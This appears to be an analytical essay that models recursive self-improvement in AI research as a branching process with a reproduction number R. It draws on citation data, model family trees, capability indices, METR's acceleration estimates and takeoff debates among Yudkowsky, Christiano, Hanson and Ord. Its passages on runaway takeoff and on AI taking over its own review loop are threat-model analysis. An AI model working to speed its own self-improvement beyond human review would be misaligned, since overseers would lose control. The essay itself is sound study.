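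In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, recorded in 2019, Hanson said that the inequality of citations is about the same in every field and period, and that the most cited papers receive a fairly small share of the total. If citation counts were lognormal and each standard deviation tripled the count, which is roughly the spread Golosovsky found for papers' appeal, the top 1% of papers would have 11% of all citations. If the counts instead followed the 3/2 law of critical cascades, a single paper would typically have about half of all citations.

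Hanson based this on research about science in general and gave no separate figures for machine learning. Golosovsky's later comparison did not cover machine learning either. It supports the similarity between fields, except among the most cited papers, which matter most for the test.

The similarity also makes the test less useful. If scientists in every field copy references in the same way, citations could be as unequal in one field as in another even if the discoveries are not. Hanson anticipated this objection, suggesting that citations might depend only on how an advance ranks within its field. He thought this unlikely, but said that comparing the value of patents across subjects might be more relevant.

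Another objection is that much AI research is unpublished. A company that finds a valuable method may keep it secret, so that nobody can cite it or the citations go to others who publish a version later. In either case, citation counts would miss some of the largest steps. A reader of Hanson's blog raised another problem, using the first nuclear bomb as an example. Many small improvements added nothing to the explosive yield on their own, but together they raised it from zero to 22 kilotons. Citations spread evenly over those improvements would not have shown the jump.

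### Two large innovations and many small ones

A more direct approach is to measure how much computing each innovation saves, as Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) did for language models in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. If an old method needs 1,000 units of computing to reach some level of performance and a new one needs 250, the new method's gain is 4.

Researchers began with a small Transformer, the type of neural network behind modern language models. They replaced one modern component at a time with an older version and measured how much more computing the model needed to reach the same prediction error. For most components, the model with the older version needed less than twice as much computing. The improvements also overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains, including the gain from the Transformer itself, predicted a 21.7-fold total gain, but the combined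 gain was only 7.9-fold.

Gundlach and colleagues then trained models of different sizes to see whether the gains depended on scale. They compared Transformers with LSTMs, an earlier type of network, and found that the Transformer's gain was 7.9 at a modest level of performance and 29 at a higher one. Extrapolating to the computing budgets of 2023 gave a gain of 352 for an early Transformer. The other innovation that depended on scale was the Chinchilla rule of 2022 for dividing a computing budget between a larger model and more training data. It corrected Kaplan scaling, an influential rule from 2020 that had put too little into data.

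| Innovation | Gain at 2023 scale | Share of total gain (logarithmic) |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352 | 72% |
| Kaplan to Chinchilla scaling | 3.7 | 16% |
| All others included | 2.6 | 12% |
| Total | 3,360 | 100% |

The shares are calculated on a logarithmic scale because the gains multiply. An earlier estimate of the total gain from 2012 to 2023, based on hundreds of historical models, was 22,000-fold. Even if the whole difference between the two estimates came from small innovations that Gundlach and colleagues missed, the two large innovations would still account for about 70% of the total.

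The main uncertainty is the extrapolation to larger models, since the largest model in these experiments had only 29 million parameters. The two innovations still accounted for most of the gain when Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference in scaling between LSTMs and Transformers by 25%. But better-tuned LSTMs might reduce the gap, and the study leaves out reasoning models, which learn to work through a problem at length before answering.

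Gundlach and colleagues describe progress as punctuated, with long periods of refinement between rare changes of architecture. That seems right for this period, although two large innovations are too few to establish a power law. The gain from each innovation also measures the importance of a single event, not the size of a cascade. The Transformer clearly had successors, including the Kaplan and Chinchilla rules, which were worked out for Transformers. Estimating R would require counting these successors and those of less famous innovations.

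The dependence on scale also explains how a sudden invention can produce smooth progress. The computing used to train notable models has grown about fourfold a year. A modern Transformer's efficiency advantage over an LSTM therefore grows about 63% a year even without new inventions, though its advantage over a slightly older Transformer does not grow. These rates imply that the advantage over LSTMs roughly doubles with every tenfold increase in computing, so the benefits of the Transformer, invented in 2017, arrived over many years.

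*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) applies this to automated AI research. If the best new algorithms work only at large scale, even a leap in their quality cannot produce arbitrarily large advances until developers have enough computing power to use them. A burst of ideas might then appear as a steady rise in AI capabilities.

### Family trees of models

Open models come closer to providing a record of triggering. Developers share them on the website Hugging Face, where others can fine-tune a model (train it further on new data), compress it, add a small adapter or merge it with another model. Many of these developers record which model they started from.

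*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) used these records to reconstruct family trees among 1.86 million models. One of IBM's Granite models, for example, had 146 descendants over five generations. Five of its 18 children were fine-tuned versions, and the rest were compressed copies. Only two of the 18, both fine-tuned, had children of their own.

Their counts also allow a rough estimate of R. Looking only at fine-tuning, they found 191,072 links from parent to child and 40,922 chains from grandparent to grandchild. Each link corresponds to one fine-tuned model, and each chain to one fine-tuned child of such a model, so these models average 40,922/191,072, or about 0.21, fine-tuned children each, which is far below 1.

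The true value is probably higher, because recent models have had little time to produce children and some developers do not record a parent. If the record were missing a random half of the links, it would also be missing three quarters of the chains, and the true R would be 0.43. For the true R to be 1, about four fifths of the links would have to be missing.

But R varies greatly between models. Some family trees are nearly 40 generations deep, which would practically never happen if every model had an R of 0.21. Other models have very many direct children. Laufer and colleagues counted about 120 million pairs of siblings, so the average fine-tuned model has about 1,250. *Identifying Disruptive Models in the Open-Source LLM Community* (2026) finds that the number of direct descendants roughly follows a power law, with a density exponent of 1.92 for models with at least five direct descendants.

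This study also shows how an average can mislead. Its network contains 61,386 base models, which are the seeds, and 653,042 models derived from others. Seeds make up 8.6% of the total, so the method that Adami and Chu applied to fossils would put R at 0.91. That method assumes that seeds and their descendants reproduce at the same rate. Here a few base models have thousands of direct children, and most of those children have no children of their own. Because most of the trees' growth occurs in the first generation, they can be very large without being near-critical.

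Users similarly prefer models close to the original. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) reports that only 7% of downloads from Hugging Face go to models two or more steps from a base model.

Growth in the ten largest trees followed an S-curve, rising quickly and then levelling off. This fits the definition of a burst, but of adaptation rather than invention, since most derived models adjust an existing system to suit a new use or a smaller computer. The records also omit the ideas that pass from one base model to the next, which matter more for AI progress. Laufer and colleagues even had to treat different sizes of the same company's model as unrelated, because developers often list each one as a separate base model.

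### A smooth index and a recent jump

Overall measures of AI progress have usually been much smoother than this history of individual innovations suggests. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) quotes Katja Grace's 2013 study of algorithms for chess, Go, physics simulations and other problems. Grace found mostly incremental improvements that formed a fairly smooth curve over periods of years.

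The research group Epoch AI combines many tests of AI models into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since September 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared, the highest score has risen by about 14 points a year. Thirteen models set records between then and June 2026, and all scored within 2.2 points (about eight weeks of progress) of the trend line.

The autumn of 2026 was less regular. On September 1 the record was still the 162.5 that an earlier Claude model had set in June, almost three points below the trend. For early November the trend predicted a score of 168, with a 90% prediction interval from 164 to 174. Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on November 9, scored 174 according to Epoch's newsletter of November 11. That score is at the top of the interval and six points above the trend, or about five months ahead of it.

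Part of the jump may come from changes to the index, because Epoch recalculates old scores as it adds data. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee) gives Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 164, while *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) gives it 166, a difference equal to a third of the jump.

It is also too early to call the jump a burst, since a burst has to end by itself. The previous acceleration has lasted. Before it, non-reasoning models had been gaining only 6 points a year, less than half the later rate. An earlier analysis by Epoch AI dated that acceleration to April 2024 and found a similar one in October 2024 in the length of tasks that AI can complete. A lasting acceleration looks more like a new method coming into use, or a higher R, than a cascade dying out.

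Progress also differs between subjects. Lee scores OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 166 overall, 170 in mathematics and 164 in software engineering. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested the index's top two models and four others on tasks from Epoch's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

The smooth trend before 2026 is only weak evidence against near-critical cascades, because many overlapping cascades can add up to nearly steady activity, as in the earlier example with 1,000 new seeds per generation. AI research has many simultaneous projects, and growth in computing spreads out the benefits of older ideas. The trend does suggest that no single cascade dominated the index for long, but thirteen records in 21 months are far too few to estimate R from how deviations fade.

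### Famous theorems in seven weeks

The proofs of late 2026 look more like a burst. On October 6 OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson explains in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that the result implies that, for many optimization problems, even slightly improving on the standard approximate solutions is infeasible in general, unless P = NP. OpenAI also proved L = BPL, which means that randomness adds no power to computers with very little memory.

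On November 20 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's AI, Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Three days later Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs of VP ≠ VNP, which means that no method using a reasonable number of additions and multiplications can compute the permanent, a quantity similar to the determinant of a matrix.

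If problems this famous had previously fallen at a rate of one a decade, the chance of three in any given seven weeks would be less than one in a million. The results therefore did not arrive independently at the old rate. Either they triggered one another, or a shared cause, such as better models, raised the rate for all of them. The two explanations predict different patterns:

| Evidence | Better models as a shared cause | Results triggering one another |
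|---|---|---|
| Timing | Results follow improvements in models | Results follow other results, even with the same model |
| Subjects | Unrelated subjects advance together | Closely related subjects advance first |
| Same problem solved twice | Companies succeed independently | The later proof depends on the earlier one |
| Content | Proofs share few new ideas | Later proofs use new steps from earlier ones |

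The evidence so far favors better models as the explanation. The Riemann hypothesis belongs to number theory, and the other results belong to theoretical computer science. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the Unique Games Conjecture for years, said that the proof of the conjecture introduces a completely new construction. Two companies also released proofs of VP ≠ VNP on the same day, although the problem had been open since the 1970s. The first announcement may have prompted the second, but OpenAI probably already had all or most of its proof.

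A single model can also produce results in very different subjects. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that during testing the company's new model solved two open problems in the physics of black holes, designed three working electronic devices and translated the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer can check. These results are unlikely to have triggered one another, and the model's general ability is a much simpler explanation of why they appeared together.

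Still, some triggering did occur. The first proof of the Riemann hypothesis had 17 million lines of computer-checked code, and within five days someone had posted a version with 76,000. Mathematicians had also proved many theorems on the assumption that the Riemann hypothesis or the Unique Games Conjecture was true, and those theorems now hold without the assumption. Because the theorems came first, the proofs of the conjectures did not trigger them. The effect is more like the percolation model, in which one discovery connects many older ones.

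Success may also have encouraged companies to spend more computing on famous problems. One result would then trigger another through attention and money, even if the proofs shared no ideas. If the theorems did trigger one another, that would be evidence about R in mathematics. R for AI research would rise only if the theorems helped people or AI systems build better AI, and it is not obvious that any of them do.

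Several kinds of data could settle the matter. The three famous results all have versions in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step of a proof. Lean files record exactly which earlier results a proof uses, so researchers could check whether any of these proofs uses a step that first appeared in another of the new proofs. These records are better evidence than a list of references, though they would miss an idea that inspired a proof without appearing in it.

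Companies could also publish every problem they attempted, including those their models failed to solve, with the date, the model and the amount of computing used. If a model failed on VP ≠ VNP in September and a better one succeeded in November with the same amount of computing, the success would probably be due to the better model. Public release dates are a poor substitute for these dates, because companies can use a model for months before releasing it.

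Data on ordinary mathematics would reduce the bias towards famous problems. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, mentions new Epoch data on how many mathematics preprints disclose AI use. If better models are the cause, AI-assisted results should increase in many unrelated subjects at about the same time. If triggering is the cause, the increase should begin in subjects close to the new proofs and spread from there.

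AI also allows an experiment that historians of human mathematics cannot run. Researchers could give a model from before October the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture and ask it to prove VP ≠ VNP. They could also give the problem to a newer model whose training data ended before October, without showing it any of the other proofs. If only the older model succeeded, that would be strong evidence of triggering, and if only the newer model succeeded, the cause would be its greater ability.

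## Mathematical models of AI improving AI research near the threshold

Better models are the most likely cause of the famous proofs of late 2026, and they also help researchers build the next models. Burtsev describes this loop with equations in which AI capability changes smoothly, without separate ideas or cascades. The reproduction number, R_AI, indicates whether a small lead in capability grows or shrinks.

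### Gain, closure, hardening and delay

The model measures capability, x, by how cheaply AI can do a fixed set of tasks. It uses the logarithm of the fall in cost, so halving every cost adds 0.69 to x. Four quantities describe how an improvement feeds back into research:

- Recursive gain, a, is the proportional rise in research productivity for each unit of x, if nothing gets in the way. With a = 3, adding 0.01 to x could make research 3% more productive.
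- Operational closure, χ, is the share of that gain that survives review, testing and training and reaches the next system. It lies between 0 and 1.
- Frontier hardening, σ, is the proportional fall in productivity for each unit of x, because the easier improvements are gone.
- Delay, τ, is the time between an improvement in AI and its effect on further research.

Closure is different from autonomy. A laboratory full of people can have high closure if they check and use the AI's work quickly. If most of a fully autonomous agent's work fails the tests, its closure is low. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review became the bottleneck at Anthropic as its AI, Claude, wrote more of the code. In that situation, a better coding model raises *a*, but χ may fall.

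The speed of progress is the product of three factors:

dx/dt = b f(x) e^Φ.

The baseline b reflects people, money and computing power. The factor f(x) shrinks at the rate σ as problems get harder. The feedback Φ rises by χa for each unit of capability that AI had at time t − τ.

### Where the threshold comes from

Suppose a lucky discovery puts a laboratory slightly ahead of its expected path, by an amount ξ. The lead has two effects. The laboratory now faces harder problems, which reduces its speed by a fraction σξ. It also has better AI, which raises its speed by a fraction χaξ, but only after the delay. If v is the speed along the expected path, the lead changes at the rate

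dξ/dt = −vσ ξ(t) + vχa ξ(t−τ).

At the threshold the lead stays constant, so ξ(t) and ξ(t−τ) are equal and the two terms cancel. This requires χa = σ. The reproduction number is therefore

R_AI = χa/σ.

With a = 3, χ = 0.88 and σ = 2.5, a lead of 0.01 raises productivity by 2.64% through better AI and lowers it by 2.5% through harder problems. R_AI is 1.06, so the lead slowly grows.

The speed v multiplies both terms, so it does not affect the threshold. A company that doubles its staff or computing power moves faster but does not necessarily get closer to self-amplification. Burtsev notes, however, that more computing power can also raise closure or shorten the delay, so in practice it may also affect how close the company is to the threshold.

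### How fast a lead grows

A lead that grows exponentially has the form e^(λt). Substituting this into the equation gives λ + vσ = vχa e^(−λτ), and near the threshold the solution is approximately

λ = vσ(R_AI − 1) / (1 + vσ R_AI τ).

This growth rate passes smoothly through zero as R_AI passes through 1, so nothing dramatic happens at the crossing. When research is very fast, the delay becomes the only limit, and the growth rate approaches

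λ = ln(R_AI)/τ.

In this limit, each cycle multiplies the lead by R_AI. At R_AI = 1.05, the lead doubles in about 14 cycles, as does a surviving cascade in a branching process at R = 1.05. With a half-year cycle, that is about seven years. Doubling takes 1.9 years at R_AI = 1.2 and one cycle, or half a year, at R_AI = 2.

Seven years is also the shortest doubling time for R_AI = 1.05 and a half-year cycle. Burtsev's reference scenarios start with vσ at 1/12 per year, and at that speed the same lead would take about 170 years to double. An AI industry could therefore stay just above the threshold for a long time without anyone noticing.

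### Four scenarios

To simulate whole trajectories, Burtsev rescales x so that 0 is the capability of AI in 2026 and 1 is the limit of the present research paradigm. Hardening is σ = 2/(1 − x), which rises from 2 at the start to 10 at x = 0.8 and grows without limit as x approaches 1. Closure starts at 0.5 and approaches 1, the delay is half a year, and only the recursive gain differs between scenarios. Burtsev places artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning broad competence across a chosen set of tasks, at x = 0.5, and artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning much greater performance on the same tasks, at x = 0.8.

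| Scenario | Recursive gain, a | Highest R_AI | Years to AGI | Years to ASI | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 0 | 0 | 24.00 | 96.00 | 72.00 |
| Smooth scaling | 0.5 | 0.18 | 21.35 | 74.13 | 52.79 |
| Weakly supercritical | 3 | 1.06 | 12.90 | 24.73 | 11.83 |
| Transient takeoff | 6 | 2.1 | 8.40 | 11.08 | 2.69 |
| Rapid transition | 15 | 5.3 | 4.50 | 4.95 | 0.45 |

These are not forecasts. Burtsev chose the 24 years in the first row to match expert surveys, one of which had a median date of 2050 for AGI. No one has directly measured recursive gain, the shape of hardening or the rise in closure, so Burtsev picked values that produce clearly different outcomes. The positions of AGI and ASI are also arbitrary.

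The scenarios better show how little the threshold itself may matter. In the weakly supercritical case, R_AI is above 1 only between x = 0.11 and x = 0.30, well before AGI. If we ignore the short delay, progress speeds up by just 2% over that interval. Yet the time between AGI and ASI is 60 years shorter than without feedback. Most of this reduction comes from feedback that is too weak to amplify itself but still offsets much of the hardening. If the 2 in the hardening formula were 2.12, R_AI would never reach 1, and the trajectory would look almost the same.

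R_AI is already above 1 at the start of the two fastest scenarios, so they describe what might follow if AI research had crossed the threshold by 2026. In the last scenario, the time from AGI to ASI is 0.45 years, which is shorter than the half-year delay, so all the feedback during that period comes from systems that had not yet reached AGI. It is doubtful that a laboratory could make so much progress before its better systems had any effect on its research.

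Hardware could slow any of these trajectories. Burtsev gives an example in which ASI needs 100 times as much computing power as AGI, and supply grows by about 28% a year (0.25 on a logarithmic scale). If supply were twice what AGI needs when AGI arrived, it would take nearly 16 years to reach the level ASI needs, compared with 11.8 years in the weakly supercritical scenario. However, the assumed growth is much slower than the fourfold yearly growth in computing power used to train notable models. At that rate, a 100-fold increase would take just over three years.

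### Several episodes of amplification

R_AI eventually falls below 1 in every scenario, because σ grows without limit as the paradigm runs out of improvements. R_AI sweeps up through the threshold, then back down through it and on towards zero. Nothing in the equations holds it near 1, so this is not self-organized criticality.

A new paradigm can start the process again. Suppose that with a = 3, research has reached x = 0.8 and R_AI has fallen to 0.3, and a new architecture then raises the limit from 1 to 2. Many easy improvements become available, σ drops from 10 to 1.7, and R_AI jumps to 1.8. If we ignore the delay, the formulas imply that progress immediately becomes nine times faster. It then speeds up by another 50% until x = 1.33, where R_AI falls below 1 again and progress starts to slow.

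Progress would therefore come in separate episodes, each lasting until researchers had used up the current paradigm. But in this example, most of the acceleration comes from the new opportunities rather than from self-amplification. A record of the episode would look much the same if R_AI had stayed below 1 throughout.

The model does not explain when new paradigms appear or how large they are, because the modeller has to put them in. This is a serious gap if AI itself starts to find them. Burtsev points out that if the limit moves outward fast enough, the supercritical period would last longer, and the separate episodes could then merge into one long acceleration.

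### Laboratories that learn from one another

One laboratory's improvements can also help others, through publications, shared software or staff who change jobs. Burtsev arranges these effects in a matrix K. Each entry K_ij is the gain laboratory i receives from an improvement at laboratory j, divided by the hardening laboratory i faces. The reproduction number for the whole network is the spectral radius of K, which for a matrix of this type is its largest eigenvalue.

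Two identical laboratories can be supercritical together even if neither is alone. Suppose each has a reproduction number of 0.7 on its own and a transfer of 0.4 from the other. If both are ahead by the same amount, each receives 0.7 + 0.4 = 1.1 times its own lead in return. The transfer has to run in both directions, as it does between chemistry and medicine in the earlier example. If one laboratory receives 0.8 and the other 0.1, the combined reproduction number is 0.98. If one of them shares nothing, it is 0.7.

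Burtsev simulates three such networks. Closed laboratories, which exchange little, take 6.13 years to get from AGI to ASI. Three open laboratories, each subcritical alone, take 2.82 years even though they put in less effort and have a longer delay. Rival national blocs put in the most effort and reach AGI first, but then take 4.45 years to reach ASI. The strength of each link is also assumed, so we cannot tell from these results whether openness speeds up AI. The results do show that R_AI measured at a single company could be below 1 when R_AI for the whole industry was above 1.

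### A minimum cycle time rules out infinite growth

Above the threshold, many simpler models predict infinite capability at a finite date. Burtsev's does too if we remove the delay and keep χa and σ constant. Let A = e^x, so that A measures efficiency directly. The equation becomes

dA/dt = b A^(1 + χa − σ).

When χa exceeds σ, the exponent is above 1, and A rises to infinity in a finite time. This version is also close to the economic models mentioned at the start. If AI does all the research, and doubling its efficiency has the same effect as doubling the number of researchers, R_AI equals the returns exponent r.

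The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, argues that the prediction of infinite capability by a finite date depends on treating feedback as instantaneous. Each new system takes time to design, train and test before it can help build the next. If every cycle takes at least some minimum time, only a finite number can finish before any given date. Each cycle adds a finite amount, so capability is still finite on that date.

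Growth can still outpace any exponential. If dA/dt = A² and A starts at 1, with one cycle as the unit of time, A reaches infinity at the end of the first cycle. If the gain arrives only once per cycle, A is 2 at the end of the first cycle, then 6, 42, 1,806 and about 3.3 million at the ends of the next four. A grows by a larger factor each cycle but remains finite at every date. A fixed delay in a continuous equation has the same effect, which is why Burtsev's model stays finite even with a constant R_AI above 1.

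Capability could become infinite at a finite date only if cycles kept getting shorter quickly enough. If the first took two years and each later one half as long as the one before, infinitely many would fit into four years. Ord considers this very unlikely. An AI can rewrite the software around a model in seconds, but that alone probably brings limited gains. Pretraining a better model takes months, and developing a new generation of chip-making equipment takes decades.

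More plausibly, cycles would shorten for a while and then stop shortening. If each cycle improved AI by 50%, going from one cycle a year to one a month would raise yearly growth from 1.5-fold to about 130-fold. Growth would be faster than exponential while cycles were shortening, then exponential until capability approached some other limit. Even without reaching a mathematical infinity, this growth could be too fast for people to manage.

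### How far the loop has closed

Several recent measurements concern the loop in these models. KSL's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports Anthropic's estimate that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from about 1% five or six months earlier. AI collaborated with people on more than 90% of the work and did none of it fully autonomously. The estimate uses a scale from Epoch AI, which has also published a list of more than sixty AI research tasks, each rated from 0 to 5 for how far AI automates it. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents this figure as one of three measures that would let the public follow AI development, along with the oversight of agents and the allocation of computing power.

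The same share of the work is consistent with different speedups. If the 26% took no time and everything else took as long as before, research would be 1.35 times as fast. If AI also doubled the speed of the rest, research would be 2.7 times as fast. R_AI cannot be calculated from a single share either, because it depends on how much extra productivity a further improvement in AI would bring.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* divides the automation of the company's own work into stages. In the current stage, agents run code and delegate hours of work to other agents. In a future stage, which has no date, agents could build and train models, which would close the loop.

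Testing AI on a single hard research task would not measure R_AI either. An AI that failed to invent a new training method, for example, might still double the number of experiments people can run. The test would also not show how quickly new methods become harder to find.

METR, an outside evaluation group, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding 19 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck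 that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

Even if these figures were all exact, we still could not calculate R_AI. On a logarithmic scale, 80% of a 1.9-fold speed-up is a factor of about 1.7. We would have to compare that boost with the loss from problems getting harder over the same period, and existing evidence does not isolate that loss. R_AI would be about 1.8 if progress would have slowed by a quarter without AI's help or any new resources, and about 0.5 if it would have slowed by two thirds.

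The figures are also very imprecise. Other reasonable analyses of the scores give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. A doubling on an index also need not mean a doubling in Burtsev's x, because progress that is steady on one scale can accelerate on another.

Even the shape of the acceleration depends on which models are counted. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that public models alone could fit a single jump when Claude Mythos arrived, with the rate of progress otherwise unchanged. Anthropic's unreleased models no longer fit that account and suggest a lasting increase in speed. In Burtsev's model, a new paradigm could produce either pattern, so we need data over a longer period to tell whether AI progress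 is speeding itself up.

Experts also disagree about how much progress speeds up when researchers work faster. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research guesses that researchers would have to work about five times as fast to double the overall rate of progress. The article also quotes an estimate by Anthropic that implies they would have to work about forty times as fast. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* concludes that existing evidence is not enough to measure or forecast the automation of AI research.

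An experiment could estimate both parts of R_AI. Two groups of researchers would try to improve the same small model with equal computing budgets, one using an older AI system and the other a newer one. The difference in their speed would give χa. A third group would use the older system but start from a better version of the small model, and how much more slowly it progressed than the first group would give σ. The results might not hold for the largest models, but the experiment would at least measure the quantities that R_AI depends on.

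### What the equations leave out

Both models are deterministic, so the same starting conditions always lead to the same trajectory. At R_AI = 1.05, every small lead grows, whereas about nine in ten cascades die out in a Poisson branching process at R = 1.05. Ord mentions the same contrast with epidemics and nuclear fission.

Leaving out chance is reasonable when thousands of small improvements are under way at once, because random variation among them averages out. It is less reasonable if progress depends on a few inventions as important as the Transformer. Neither model can produce random bursts. The episodes in Burtsev's model occur exactly when the modeller moves the limit. To produce bursts of unpredictable size, a model would need new paradigms to arrive at random, or each improvement to trigger a random number of others.

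## Would AI progress near the critical point come in bursts or run away?

A branching process supplies the element of chance that Burtsev's equations leave out, but it takes R as given. Whether AI progress comes in bursts or runs away depends mainly on how R changes as AI improves. The argument for bursts has five premises:

1. Improvements to AI trigger further improvements.
2. Each one triggers about one more on average, so R is near 1.
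3. Some feedback brings R back towards 1 whenever it moves away.
4. This feedback acts quickly enough to end large cascades before they have used up most of what there is to discover.
5. Cascades remain visible as separate bursts, because seeds are rare or because a few improvements are far more important than the rest.

Improvements almost certainly trigger others, since AI systems already write much of the code for their successors. We don't know whether R is near 1, because we can't tell from the family trees of models or from METR's figures. Most of the disagreement about takeoff is about the third premise.

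### A narrow target

In *Recursive Self-Improvement*, Yudkowsky (2008) argued that an AI redesigning its own methods of thinking would probably either stall or improve explosively. He gave two examples of programs that stalled. An optimizing compiler, which makes other programs run faster, can speed itself up once but gains nothing more after that. Eurisko, a 1980s program that could revise its own rules of thumb, made some useful revisions and then stopped making progress.

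Yudkowsky based his case for an explosion on history. Natural selection, acting with roughly constant strength, improved brains at a steady or slightly rising pace. Human brains then stayed much the same for ten thousand years while knowledge grew exponentially or faster. An AI that could redesign its own mind would use its knowledge to improve the mind that produced it. Yudkowsky concluded that only exactly the right law of diminishing returns would take it through the "extremely narrow soft-takeoff keyhole" between the two outcomes. Hanson replied that earlier kinds of growth had also opened up new kinds of growth, so the question was how similar those cases were to this one.

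The range of multiplication factors that gives slow growth is wider when generations are longer. Yudkowsky's example was a reactor in which each neutron leads to either 0.9994 or 1.0006 others. At 1.0006, a surviving chain takes about 1,155 generations to double. That is fast in a reactor only because its generations are so short. With six-month generations, doubling would take nearly 580 years.

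Suppose we call a takeoff gradual if a surviving cascade takes between one and thirty years to double. With six-month generations, R has to be between 1.01 and 1.41. With one-week generations, it has to be between 1.0004 and 1.013, a range about thirty times narrower. Yudkowsky was thinking of a program that rewrites its own code, which could have very short generations. The range of R that gives a gradual takeoff is much wider if important improvements require training a new model for months.

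If AI takes over research gradually, R may rise smoothly from well below 1 to well above it, passing through the narrow range near 1 on the way. Yudkowsky's argument then implies only that R won't stay in that range for long.

### Thresholds and small steps

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares use the reactor example again in *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, part of the online material for their book about superintelligence. They argue that a smooth change in a cause can have a very uneven effect, and they see a similar threshold between chimpanzees and humans, whose brains differ mainly in size. Nobody knows where such thresholds lie for AI. Crossing one might take a model three or four times larger, or a new architecture and a decade of research.

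The alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued in 2018 that slightly weaker AI would come before extremely powerful AI and would already transform the economy. He therefore expected world output to double over some four-year period before it first doubled in a single year. In *Comments on "Takeoff Speeds"* (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021), Yudkowsky replied that a nearly critical reactor existed only an hour before the first critical one. He argued that an earlier system with 95% of the technology need not have even 10% of the effect. Christiano had already addressed the comparison with chimpanzees in his 2018 essay. He argued that evolution did not select chimpanzees for usefulness, whereas AI developers aim for it, so the usefulness of AI should rise more steadily.

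The branching model supports part of each argument. Cascades are already large just below the critical point, averaging 20 events at R = 0.95. But they serve as a warning only if R stays in that range long enough for people to notice. The disagreement is therefore partly about how fast R rises.

Hanson doubts that AI progress will come mainly from large steps. In *Is the City-ularity Near?* (2010), he compares minds to cities, whose parts depend on one another so closely that gradual improvement works better than a complete redesign. He told AI Impacts that innovation consists mostly of many small advances and a few bigger ones. The largest jumps in the best locomotives since about 1800, for example, make up a small part of the total improvement. Big insights also need many small complementary ones before they work well, which spreads out their effects. Hanson accepts that AlphaGo was a large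 step, but considers it in line with the previous seventy years of computing.

Bergal (2019), one of the interviewers, points out that if progress is not lumpy, we should expect a lot of warning before AI arrives. Hanson also thought at the time that human-level AI was at least a century away. The achievements of 2026 make that hard to believe, but his view of step sizes does not depend on that timeline.

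However, progress in small steps can still run away. Every event in the simple branching process has the same size, yet cascades can grow without end when R is above 1. Hanson's evidence is about whether single innovations produce visible jumps, and we can infer little from it about how many further innovations each one triggers.

### The reply from self-organized criticality

A system is unlikely to hit a narrow target by chance, but it can easily reach one if something keeps pushing it there. Simulated sandpiles, for example, settle at their critical density without anyone setting it. Yudkowsky's keyhole requires a fixed law of diminishing returns that happens to have the right shape, whereas a feedback mechanism only has to raise R when it is below 1 and lower it when it is above 1.

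Anyone making this reply must identify such a feedback in AI research and show that it works in both directions and is fast relative to the length of a generation. If the feedback takes six months to respond and a generation takes one week, activity at R = 1.05 grows 3.6-fold before the feedback acts, while activity at R = 1.5 grows about 38,000-fold. If a generation also takes six months, activity grows for only one generation before the feedback acts.

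The feedback must also persist despite attempts to remove it. Unlike grains in a sandpile, which gain nothing from a steeper slope, AI companies profit from faster progress and work hard to eliminate whatever slows them down. A capable AI might help them do so.

### What could hold R near 1

Four limits on AI research might provide this feedback:

| Candidate | During a surge | In a quiet period | Speed of response |
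|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power | Projects compete for it, and R falls | Spare capacity raises R | Immediate, but companies keep buying more |
| Human review | Backlogs lower R | Backlogs clear, and R recovers | Days or weeks, until AI does the reviewing |
| Harder problems | Easy improvements run out, and R falls | R recovers only if new opportunities appear | As fast as the research itself |
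| Regulation | Alarm may lead to restrictions | Governments may relax them | Probably months or years |

Human review seems to fit best, because it responds quickly and in both directions. But a limit on capacity can hold R at 1 without producing bursts. Suppose each accepted improvement leads to 1.5 proposals, and reviewers can accept at most 100 a week. While output is low, R is 1.5 and activity grows. Once output reaches the limit, 100 accepted improvements lead to 150 proposals, of which reviewers accept 100. R is now 1, but progress is a steady 100 improvements a week. If AI then took over the reviewing, R would return to 1.5, with a backlog of proposals to work through.

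Self-organized criticality therefore needs feedback that brings R to 1 while activity is still low. A ceiling on activity produces a different pattern. Ord notes in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that a limit on the absolute speed of progress would turn an explosion into linear growth, and a limit on its percentage growth rate would turn it into exponential growth.

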